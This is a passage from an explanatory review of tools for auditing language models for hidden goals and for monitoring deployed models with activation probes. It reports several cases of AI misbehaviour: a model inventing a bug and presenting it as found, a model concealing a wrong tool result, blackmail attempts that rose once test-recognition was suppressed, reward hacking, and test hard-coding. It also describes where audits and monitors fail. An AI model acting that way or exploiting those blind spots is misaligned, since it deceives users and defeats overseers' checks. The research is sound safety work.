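| 3 | Model and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Forced openings and keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | They didn't | Over 14 | Over 70 |

Team 1's only researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at the features active on the full stop. After checking almost 200 features, they found one for reward model bias, and the training texts that activated it most were the invented documents. They would have found this feature much sooner if they had looked at the word "behaviors" instead.

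Team 3 made the model begin its answers like a private note about what it should avoid mentioning. Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, and searching the training data for those words would have turned up the documents. But the team had found them slightly earlier through a lucky search for a fictional person's name.

#### What the sparse autoencoders contributed

Team 1's feature may have worked like a search tool, as an index to the training data, though Marks and colleagues at first thought it had revealed hidden knowledge. When they later entered Team 1's sentence into an ordinary search tool that ranks documents by similarity of meaning, one of the invented documents came 20th. The search tool never used the audited model, so this success can't have come from the model's hidden knowledge.

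Features also worked where search failed. A search based on a recipe with unwanted chocolate found nothing useful, because the recipe doesn't mention AI, but features for reward model bias were active on such answers. The researchers also gave the model 100 ordinary questions and checked which features were active on the marker that opens its answer. Of the 83 features active there more than 90% of the time, two were for reward model bias. This is better evidence that the features reflected something in the model, although by then the researchers knew what to look for.

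#### What outside auditors need

Team 4 had neither the training data nor access to the model's internals, and the missing data seems to explain more of its failure, though four teams of different sizes are limited evidence. Team 3 could have used the internals but in practice worked only with prompts and data. Without the data, Team 4 couldn't rule out that the developer had simply trained the model to have each odd habit. Its failure therefore doesn't show that outside auditors need activations.

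Prompting could also have revealed the biases. The model could list all 52 when asked directly about the Oxford study, but Team 4 didn't think to ask. Marks and colleagues later found that the model also revealed important information about the biases when it wasn't answering as an assistant. It did so in 11.4% of its continuations of plain text about the assistant's strange behaviour, and in 1.2% of conversations where it wrote the user's side.

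An outside auditor should therefore ask for a sample of the training data as well as activations, and for permission to choose the opening words of the model's replies and to submit plain text. Researchers who want to practise with full access can use the copy of the model and data that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

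### Turning an activation into sentences

A dictionary can reveal a hidden goal only if it has a feature for that goal. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which automated auditors solved the secret-goal test with a dictionary trained partly on the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other text. The paper's own tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes each activation in ordinary sentences, without a dictionary.

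The tool has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes in one activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads the description, without seeing the activation, and tries to rebuild the activation from it. Training minimises the average squared error:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is an activation, z is the verbaliser's description of it, and R(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which makes descriptions that lead to small errors more likely.

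The earlier sentence about a hospital's accountants shows why this favours informative descriptions. Its activation was (1.8, 1.7, 3.6). If the description mentions both the hospital and the accounts, the reconstructor might produce (1.8, 1.6, 3.6), with a squared error of 0.01. If it mentions only the hospital, the reconstructor might produce (1.8, 0, 2.4), with an error of 4.33.

The verbaliser writes nonsense at first because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text before each activation. The reconstructions explained 30 to 40% of the variation in activations after this initial training, and 60 to 80% after full training. The unexplained 20 to 40% is large enough to include information about a hidden goal.

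The training formula doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Researchers can also use descriptions for causal tests. In one experiment, the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for a random odd number. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt the activations from the old and new versions, and steered the model with the difference. This made the model give odd numbers much more often, and had a larger effect than steering with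 a random vector. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

Other tools, called activation oracles, answer an auditor's questions about an activation instead of describing it freely. An auditor can ask, for example, whether the model represents the user as a child. But a question suggests an answer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple wording changes could shift the scores of the oracles they trained by about 10%. Free descriptions are more useful when the auditor doesn't yet know what to ask.

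### What the workspace lens reads and misses

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, introduced a cheaper tool called the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to an activation at one layer affects the model's final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts to get a single matrix for each layer, J. The lens then scores every token in the vocabulary:

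scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here h is the activation, norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and W is the model's final matrix. The highest-scoring words are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later. Averaging over many texts removes effects specific to one text.

In one demonstration, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The model copied the sentence, and partway through the word "crookedly" the lens's top word was "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens gave "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones.

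The lens reads only a small part of each activation, at most 10% of the variation, but that part strongly affects what the model can report. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then swapped its representation for that of another sport. The new sport appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the part that the lens reads, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest.

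The lens can miss a concept because it produces single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. The lens also doesn't show how concepts are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might appear together without any sign that the model is counting the spider's legs. In roughly the first third of the layers, its output is mostly unreadable, so it can miss concepts there too.

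The most serious gap for an audit is that the lens can miss what the model does automatically. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a past-tense passage, it used the right tense, but the word "past" didn't appear in the lens. The word appeared only when the researchers asked when the events took place. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a well-practised harmful behaviour might escape the lens in the same way.

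### Two faults in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and the model answered in Russian.

The descriptions referred to a Russian speaker even before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers replaced the vodka with champagne, the model still answered in Russian. They examined five conversations in which the model had switched to five different languages. In each, the descriptions mentioned the language of the answer well before the answer began, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original languages.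 This supports the explanation independently of the descriptions.

Gurnee and colleagues later gave an automated auditor the lens and the same Russian conversation. The auditor found no specifically Russian words before "vodka" and concluded that the model hadn't yet represented the user as Russian. The champagne test suggests that the lens missed something, although it doesn't show at which token the model identified the user as Russian.

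The other fault appeared when the researchers had Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem using a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different answer. Because the model had instructions to report results accurately, this looked like possible deception.

The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own result. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. To check, they traced how features contributed to the answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active while the model read the question, contributed more than a feature for numbers ending in 92, active on the tool's result. This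 confirms that the answer came from the model's own calculation, but it doesn't show what the model intended.

In a similar test, the lens showed "hiding" before the tool returned anything and "secret" just after the wrong result. Gurnee and colleagues attribute "hiding" to the system prompt, which described tool results as private. An auditor who read only the list of words might have reported that the model planned to deceive.

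In another case, the model's intentions were clearer. Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in operating-system code, added one itself and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" on the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. The model's actions already show that it misled the user, and the lens adds evidence that it represented the bug as fake when it decided to add it.

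### When to trust a description

The descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean royal records, one description named a historical source that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check descriptions against the original texts. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share didn't fall with more training.

Most of the false claims were related to the text. Claims about the text's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this test was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true.

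The researchers therefore look for themes in the descriptions and give more weight to claims that recur across tokens. They check what they can against the text and use the descriptions mainly to form hypotheses, which they test by other methods.

These rules come from claims about the text, but an auditor mostly needs claims about the model, for example that it suspects it is being tested. Nobody can check such claims by rereading the conversation, and the rules may work less well for them. Repetition is also weaker evidence than it seems, because neighbouring activations contain much of the same information and the same verbaliser describes them all. Ten similar descriptions could therefore share one mistake.

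The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it may infer more than an activation contains. If an activation represents an executive's affair and an AI system's imminent shutdown, the verbaliser might describe the scene as a safety test even if the audited model doesn't represent it as one. A linear probe or a sparse autoencoder has much less capacity to add information that isn't in the activation.

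### Recognising a test without mentioning it

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared 0% misaligned in Anthropic's evaluations, partly because it could tell when Anthropic was testing it. Developers can count how often a model mentions being in a test, but that misses cases where the model recognises a test without mentioning it.

#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

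Gurnee and colleagues studied this in a test where Sonnet 4.5 reads a company's emails. The emails show that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. While the model read them, the lens showed "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional".

The researchers then removed the directions for about 30 words of this kind, including "fictional", "simulation" and "benchmark". The model then said it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%), up from none. Recognising the test had therefore suppressed some bad behaviour, although the model still refused in most runs, often because it judged blackmail to be wrong. An auditor repeating this should also remove the directions for the same number of unrelated words as a control.

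#### Three checks on the readings

Because nobody can directly observe whether a model represents its situation as a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should make such a belief more or less likely and checked whether the readings changed accordingly. For each conversation with Opus 4.6, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens in the answers and counted the conversation as test-aware if any description referred to a test. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the checks with the lens, using a score based on the words "fictional" and "simulation".

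| Check | Natural language autoencoder | Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Compare tests with real use | More than 5% of conversations flagged in 10 of 16 sets of tests, against 4% of real coding sessions | Higher than in coding sessions for 12 of 16 sets |
| Steer towards or away from the idea of a test | Rose and fell as expected in all six sets | The same in all six |
| Rewrite test prompts to look like real requests | Equal or lower in all 11 sets, though several differences were within the noise | Lower in all 11, and clearly so in eight |

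In seven of the ten sets with raised readings, the model never mentioned a test in its output. The two methods also tended to agree on individual tokens. If one picks a token that the autoencoder flagged and one that it didn't, the flagged token has the higher lens score about 85% of the time.

A tool that responded only to exam-like wording would pass both the comparison with real use and the test with rewritten prompts, even if the model drew no conclusion from the wording. Steering helps to rule this out, but it puts the idea of a test into the activations, where the tools then find it. In the blackmail experiment, removing the representation changed what the model did, which is evidence the other checks don't provide.

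The percentages also don't estimate how strongly the model believes it is in a test. The method flags a conversation if it flags any one of 50 tokens, so a small error rate per token becomes a much larger one per conversation. If it wrongly flagged one token in 1,000, it would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, of conversations in which the model had no awareness of being tested. It can also miss real cases. In the blackmail test, the model mentioned a test in more conversations than the autoencoder flagged, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only to compare one set of tests with another.

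### Automated auditors and the secret goal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the secret-goal model and had an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigate it. The agent could talk to the model and use different combinations of other tools. The agent succeeded if its report showed that the model knew of reward model biases as a documented phenomenon. The researchers trained both the natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text that did not include the invented documents.

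| Training data the agent could search | Effect of the natural language autoencoder | Effect of the sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Some runs found the goal, which earlier tools hadn't reliably achieved | No reliable gain |
| All of it | Higher success rate | No reliable gain |
| Only the general text, including the invented documents | No gain, because searching already worked well | No reliable gain |

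In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in the answer and read the natural language autoencoder's descriptions across the text. Some described the behaviour as a known reward model bias. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them. The natural language autoencoder mainly helped the agent connect the odd habits, and didn't significantly increase the number the agent found.

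This result partly solves the problem that Team 4 faced, since an agent can sometimes find the goal without any training data. The agent still needs the model's weights, because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model and reads its activations. Some of what the verbaliser writes may come from its own memory of the invented documents rather than from the activation. That hardly matters for this audit, because the copy learned about the documents from the same training, but it would matter if the auditor wanted to know what the model was representing at a particular moment.

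Two choices also affected the result. The researchers had changed an earlier grading rule to allow evidence from the model's internals as proof, which helps tools that read them. They also read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located the concept of reward model bias. The output of an autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor without that earlier work would have to try several layers, each with its own autoencoder. For Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, the main part of autoencoder training took a day and a half on 16 H100 graphics processors.

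The lens takes far fewer resources, and Gurnee and colleagues used it to find the words "reward" and "bias" in this secret-goal model. Both were among the lens's top 25 words even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a similar model without the goal. However, the researchers knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't would see them among words such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot", and might overlook them.

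In another test, an automated auditor judged 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six conversations. It did about as well with the lens as with the natural language autoencoder on four of them. On the even-number experiment, it scored 4.5 out of 10 with the lens and 10.0 with the autoencoder, and on the Russian conversation it scored 6.0 and 9.9. The comparison favours the autoencoder because the accepted answers came from the study that introduced it.

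### Comparing a model before and after training

An auditor who has an earlier version of a model can look for what changed. This leaves out everything that the latest training didn't affect, so there is less to read. The auditor runs both versions on the same prompts, averages the activations just before the answers, and projects the difference onto each feature's direction:

change in a feature = (average after − average before) · v

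Suppose the average activation moves from (2, 1, 3) to (2.1, 3, 4.4), a difference of (0.1, 2, 1.4). With the earlier concept vectors, the change is 1.18 for medicine and 2.44 for accounting, so the auditor would investigate accounting first.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers used this approach to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad answers in one field, such as harmful medical advice, can start to behave badly on unrelated topics. They compared models before and after such training and found several features that represented misaligned characters. The one with the strongest effect represented a toxic persona. Steering with it could increase or reduce the bad behaviour, and its activity helped predict which models would misbehave.

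A dictionary trained on the earlier version of a model may have no feature for something the new training added. Comparing neurons avoids part of this problem. Further training starts from the existing network, so an auditor can compare each neuron before and after. Shone and Dunlap did this and found that unlearning had made some neurons many times more active. They needed no new dictionary for the comparison, but someone still has to work out what the changed neurons do.

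The comparison can also show when a tendency first appeared. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to four versions of a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. They used 40 ordinary programming requests, forced each answer to begin with "I", and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly". The version without the relevant training produced essentially none. The words appeared after the model was trained on invented documents about cheating and became more common after reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Safety training made them less common but did not eliminate them.

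The words were already present before reinforcement learning had rewarded any cheating, so an auditor can't tell from their presence alone whether the model has learned to cheat or has only been trained on a lot of text about it. The auditor still has to test how the model behaves, or remove the model's internal directions for those words and see whether the behaviour changes.

In real audits, most differences between versions of a model from different training stages will be harmless. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model that could only continue text with the assistant trained from it. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the assistant while it was still reading the message, but only words like "pain" and "now" in the earlier version. Training a useful assistant produces many such changes, and an auditor would have to pick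 out a hidden goal among them. Marks and colleagues briefly tried comparing training stages of the secret-goal model, but it didn't help.

### Which tools help an investigator

Ranking auditing tools requires testing them on more than one secret goal. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B covering 14 hidden behaviours, including flattering users, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It had ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

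| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forced openings, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations from the automated testing program Petri | 30.9% |
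| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools didn't use activations, and they worked only with a helper model that wrote many varied prompts. On its own, the agent didn't try plain text in two-thirds of the runs where it could have.

How well the tools worked depended on how the researchers had trained the behaviour. Some models learned it from documents about the behaviour and others from examples of it. To make the models keep it secret, the researchers showed them discreet answers, and for some models they also penalised confessions. On models trained with documents and without these penalties, tools that used the models' internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with the penalties, these tools lowered it by more than three percentage points on average.

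Access to a model's internals did help in some cases, such as a model that was sceptical about AI regulation only when the user discussed specific laws. In the easiest version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two methods that used a helper model.

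A tool can also find the right evidence without improving the result. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never found the cheating. Steering towards honesty did worse, because the steered models often produced false confessions, which the agent pursued.

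The study came out before natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, so it doesn't show how those methods would rank. A more capable agent might also make better use of the same evidence. For now, auditors should try varied prompts first and use readings of the model's internals to suggest further questions.

### Planted goals and natural ones

All these success rates come from goals that researchers planted, which may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. A goal that arose from millions of varied training tasks might be spread more widely. The secret-goal model had also read documents that stated the biases, and it sometimes revealed them in response to an empty prompt. A goal that arises by accident may have no such documents behind it and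 no agreed name for the verbaliser to use.

*AuditBench* supports this worry. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and given mild secrecy training, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on examples and penalised for confessing. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so the difference came from the training. Nobody knows which group is more like a model whose hidden behaviour arose naturally.

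Planted goals may also be harder to find than accidental ones in one respect, because researchers train models with planted goals to withstand questioning. A model with an accidental goal might reveal it when asked. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced introspection adapters, which train a model to report behaviours it has learned. These might work better on a model that has never learned to hide anything.

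The findings from Claude models show that the tools can also reveal things nobody planted, including faulty translation data and unspoken recognition of tests. But the auditors had already seen wrong answers in the first case and knew which belief to look for in the second. It is harder to find a goal that has produced no symptoms and that nobody has thought of. Anthropic has also tested auditors on three models that sabotage the company during internal use but generally behave normally elsewhere. These models don't try to hide the sabotage, so they mainly test whether auditors look in the right setting.

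This uncertainty limits how reassuring a clean audit can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the audit never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing lowers that chance to 5.2% if the audit would detect 51% of such goals, but only to 8.0% if it would detect 22%.

In August 2026, Anthropic's second risk report raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating to reflect uncertainty, not new evidence. New readings of activations therefore didn't cause the increase.

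## Monitoring a deployed model

Even a careful audit can miss something, and people may still ask a model with no hidden goals to help with a crime. Developers therefore also check models while people use them. The checks have to run on every conversation, usually without a person watching.

### From an entry to an alarm

The developer first chooses a concept and decides what counts as an instance of it. "Computer security" would be a poor choice for catching people who are planning cyberattacks, because students and the engineers who defend networks often discuss it too. "A request for help breaking into someone else's system" would be better. The labelled examples should include many harmless security questions, so that the detector learns to distinguish them from such requests.

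The detector then scores each token. A linear probe does this with one learned weight for each number in the activation:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights, b is an offset, and p lies between 0 and 1. Abdelwahab and colleagues used such probes to follow their four concepts through 32-sentence stories. In the stories about ambition, only the two sentences that linked the paragraphs contained the concept. In one story, the probe's score rose above 0.5 when new words implied ambition and fell below 0.5 once the text moved on to something else.

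Next, the detector combines the token scores into one score for the conversation. One way to do this is to take the highest average over any three neighbouring tokens. Suppose a conversation has 1,000 tokens, of which three in a row score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1. This method gives it a score of 0.9, but gives 0.37 to a harmless conversation in which a single stray token scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.1. Averaging all the tokens would give the first conversation a score of 0.10 and miss the request. Taking the maximum would catch the request, but would also raise an alarm about the harmless conversation.

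The developer also has to set a threshold for the alarm. A lower threshold catches more bad conversations and flags more harmless ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind built detectors for requests for help with cyberattacks. On their validation data, they chose the threshold that gave the lowest value of

(50 × false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts + 5 × share of attacks missed) / 55

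An alarm has to trigger a response, such as stopping the answer, steering the model towards a safe one, holding back an action, or sending the case to a slower classifier or a person. Acting on a warning can do harm even if the detector is good. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a monitor whose interventions could lower the success rate even though its ranking score was 0.94, where 1 is perfect.

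### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are bad, and that a detector catches 90% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, or 10,089 in total, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are right. In general,

share of alarms that are right = dr / (dr + f(1 − r))

where d is the share of bad conversations that the detector catches, f is the share of harmless ones that it flags, and r is the share of conversations that are bad. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one harmless conversation in 11,000.

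If every alarm ended the conversation, the system would cut off 9,999 innocent users along with the 90 it was meant to stop. A second check on the 10,089 flagged conversations is more practical, because they make up only 1% of the traffic. If the second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones. In practice, two detectors often make mistakes on the same texts, so the gain would be smaller.

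Kramár and colleagues treat a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the false alarm rate as offset by a fall of 1 point in the missed attack rate. This gives the false alarm rate ten times the weight, but it is still lenient when attacks are this rare. Among the million conversations, it means allowing 1,000 more false alarms to catch one more attack. A developer might accept that if an alarm only leads to a quick second check, but not if it leads to a suspended account.

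Common measures of accuracy can hide this problem. One is the chance that a detector scores a random bad text higher than a random harmless one. Suppose that 20% of bad texts score just below the top 1% of harmless texts, and every other pair is in the right order. The measure is 1 − 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.998, yet a threshold strict enough to flag fewer than 1% of harmless texts would miss a fifth of the bad ones. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* also points to evidence that a detector with 0.998 on this measure may be detecting some difference between the two sets of texts other than malicious content.

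### What access to activations adds

Beaglehole and colleagues tested detectors that combine readings from every layer. For some tests they report accuracy, and for others they report F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right, P, with the share of bad texts caught, R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

These are their results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o's results when they asked it to judge the same texts:

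| Test | Best detector using a Recursive Feature Machine | Logistic regression across layers | Linear regression across layers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval: hallucinated answers | 93.8% | 93.5% | 92.9% | 65.2% |
| FAVA: texts with a hallucination | 68.4% | 61.4% | 66.1% | 66.9% |
| HaluEval-Wild: six kinds of question that invite hallucinations | 70.2% | 66.7% | 63.7% | 46.2% |
| ToxicChat: toxic language (F1) | 0.729 | 0.682 | 0.687 | 0.544 |
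| AgentHarm: harmful content (F1) | 0.815 | 0.720 | 0.798 | 0.127 |
| TruthGen: untruthful answers (F1) | 0.890 | 0.874 | 0.884 | 0.899 |

On HaluEval, the detector beat GPT-4o by 28.6 percentage points, but beat plain logistic regression by only 0.3. The information was in the activations, and an ordinary method could extract nearly all of it. The first column also has an advantage because it shows the best of several variants. On FAVA and HaluEval-Wild, the results varied by about 3 to 9 points between random splits of the data, so most of the differences between methods on those datasets could be noise. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, linear regression was slightly ahead on ToxicChat, at 0.754 against 0.751.

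The Recursive Feature Machine helped more when the researchers used directions learned from question answering to detect hallucinations in general. Its best F1 was 0.721, compared with 0.638 for logistic regression across layers and 0.244 for logistic regression at the best single layer. A monitor often has to work on texts unlike its training examples, so this result is a better argument for the method than the HaluEval score.

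Internal access doesn't fully explain the detectors' lead over GPT-4o. The HaluEval detectors learned from about 12,000 labelled examples, while GPT-4o had only instructions. A fairer comparison would train a text classifier on the same labels. On ToxicChat, a text-only classifier built for that dataset had an F1 of 0.772, higher than every detector that used activations. GPT-4o's score of 0.127 on AgentHarm is also suspiciously low. If half the texts were harmful, a judge that flagged everything would score 0.67, so GPT-4o's score may reflect how readily it flagged texts more than its ability to recognise harmful ones.

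GPT-4o is also an old model to use as a judge. Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, which had weighted error rates of 2.0% and 2.2%. The probe they selected had an error rate of 2.6%, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had a higher error rate than the probe, at 3.7%.

In a newer comparison, the probe did better. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages in records of agents at work, while Kimi K3, a language model reading the text, caught 72.7%. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless records.

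This result doesn't show that Beam's activations contain evidence missing from the text. A language model produced the labels by reading each conversation and answering a series of questions about it, with several calls per passage, so a text reader with enough time can match them. The probe trained on over a million labelled passages and learned to reproduce those judgements with far less computation. Passages also went unlabelled if the questions led to conflicting answers, so the score is probably a poor measure of performance on borderline cases.

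### Features, neurons and trained probes

A dictionary feature can also serve as a detector. In dictionaries like Gemma Scope 2, where each feature has its own threshold, reading one feature can take as little computation as a linear probe, with one multiplication for each number in the activation. The Qwen team's dictionaries keep only the 50 or 100 strongest features, so the monitor has to calculate the strengths of all 65,000 to determine whether one is active. With activations of 4,096 numbers, that takes about 270 million multiplications per token instead of 4,096.

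Nobody has to label examples to find features. But absorption can leave gaps in what they detect, and features gave no general advantage on unfamiliar texts in the Google DeepMind tests described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Shone and Dunlap's neuron-based detectors needed no labels, but they usually did worse than trained classifiers. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and the words they promoted.

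Neurons and features are most useful when a new concern comes up and the developer has no examples yet. If people start asking a model for help with a new kind of fraud, for example, the developer could start monitoring a few relevant neurons on the first day, have people check the conversations this flags, and train a probe on the results. The developer should also check some conversations that weren't flagged, or the probe will miss the same cases the neurons missed.

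### Probes in production

Kramár and colleagues' findings went into the probes that now monitor public versions of Gemini. In their tests, they compared the selected probe with a simple one that averages its score over all tokens, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge:

| Test | Selected probe | Averaging probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
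| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| False alarms on ordinary, very long prompts | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 70.5% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks that another model had disguised | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

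If 100 of a million conversations were attacks, the selected probe would raise about 91 true alarms and 7,000 false ones at the rates measured on short prompts. The probe therefore works better as a first stage. The system accepts the probe's result when the score is very low or very high, and sends the other prompts to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either detector alone. One such combination was more accurate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

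These probes read only what the user sends. Reflection AI's probe also reads the model's answer and actions, which matters because a harmful request can lead to a harmless reply. If the developer labelled the whole conversation as harmful, the probe would learn to flag refusals too. Alfano and colleagues therefore labelled each passage of a conversation separately. The score should rise during the request, fall if the model refuses, and rise again if it later starts to help.

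The probe has about 350,000 parameters and updates a running summary at each token, so it needs the same amount of computation per token however long the conversation gets. With 64 people using the model at once, it reduced output speed by 0.6%. That figure assumes the probe runs on an additional graphics processor, which the developer has to pay for.

The researchers also replayed recorded attacks on Beam, counting an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response. By this measure, the probe reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The measure is fair if the system holds back each response until it is finished, but if users see the text as the model writes it, a flag at the last token comes too late to block the attack.

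### Catching models that cheat

Monitors can watch for misconduct by the model as well as by its users. One form is reward hacking, where a model gets a high score on a task without doing it as intended, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50 to 96% of runs, across three benchmarks and three open models: Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. The examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution, so many were much less serious than breaking into another computer.

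The researchers used difference of means on simple, artificial code examples to find a direction associated with cheating. To see what it represented, they found the internet texts that activated it most. One described computers that manufacturers had designed to do well on speed tests but not in ordinary use. Another described an image-processing program that hid information it would need later. Neither resembles the code examples, which suggests that the direction covers gaming a measure in general. But texts that activate the direction moderately need checking too, just as they do when naming features.

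According to Goodfire, probes for this signal caught cheating that language models missed when reading the written reasoning, and the probes also worked on data unlike their training data. The scale of monitoring is a strong reason to use them. One Anthropic investigation of security incidents involved 481 million records of model activity, far more than people could read and very expensive to check with a second language model.

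False alarms matter less here because cheating is so common. If half of 1,000 runs involve cheating, a detector with the error rates from the base-rate example raises 450 true alarms and 5 false ones. A false alarm also does less harm, since it may only pause a training run or send someone to inspect a task that seems impossible to solve honestly. The detector would do worse in ordinary use if cheating were rarer there. If the model cheated on one task in 1,000, only about 8% of the alarms would be correct.

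### When written reasoning reveals less

Developers have usually monitored models by reading their answers and written reasoning. The latest models put less of their reasoning into words, so Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read activations. One of the Anthropic team's main aims is now to catch misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words.

The argument is stronger for monitors that track why a model acts as it does than for monitors that detect harmful requests. A text classifier can check the user's message for a request for help with a cyberattack, however little the model writes. But when the model writes less, it leaves less evidence of its reasons. If a model passes a programming test by recognising the expected answers, its code may look normal and its written reasoning may not mention how it passed.

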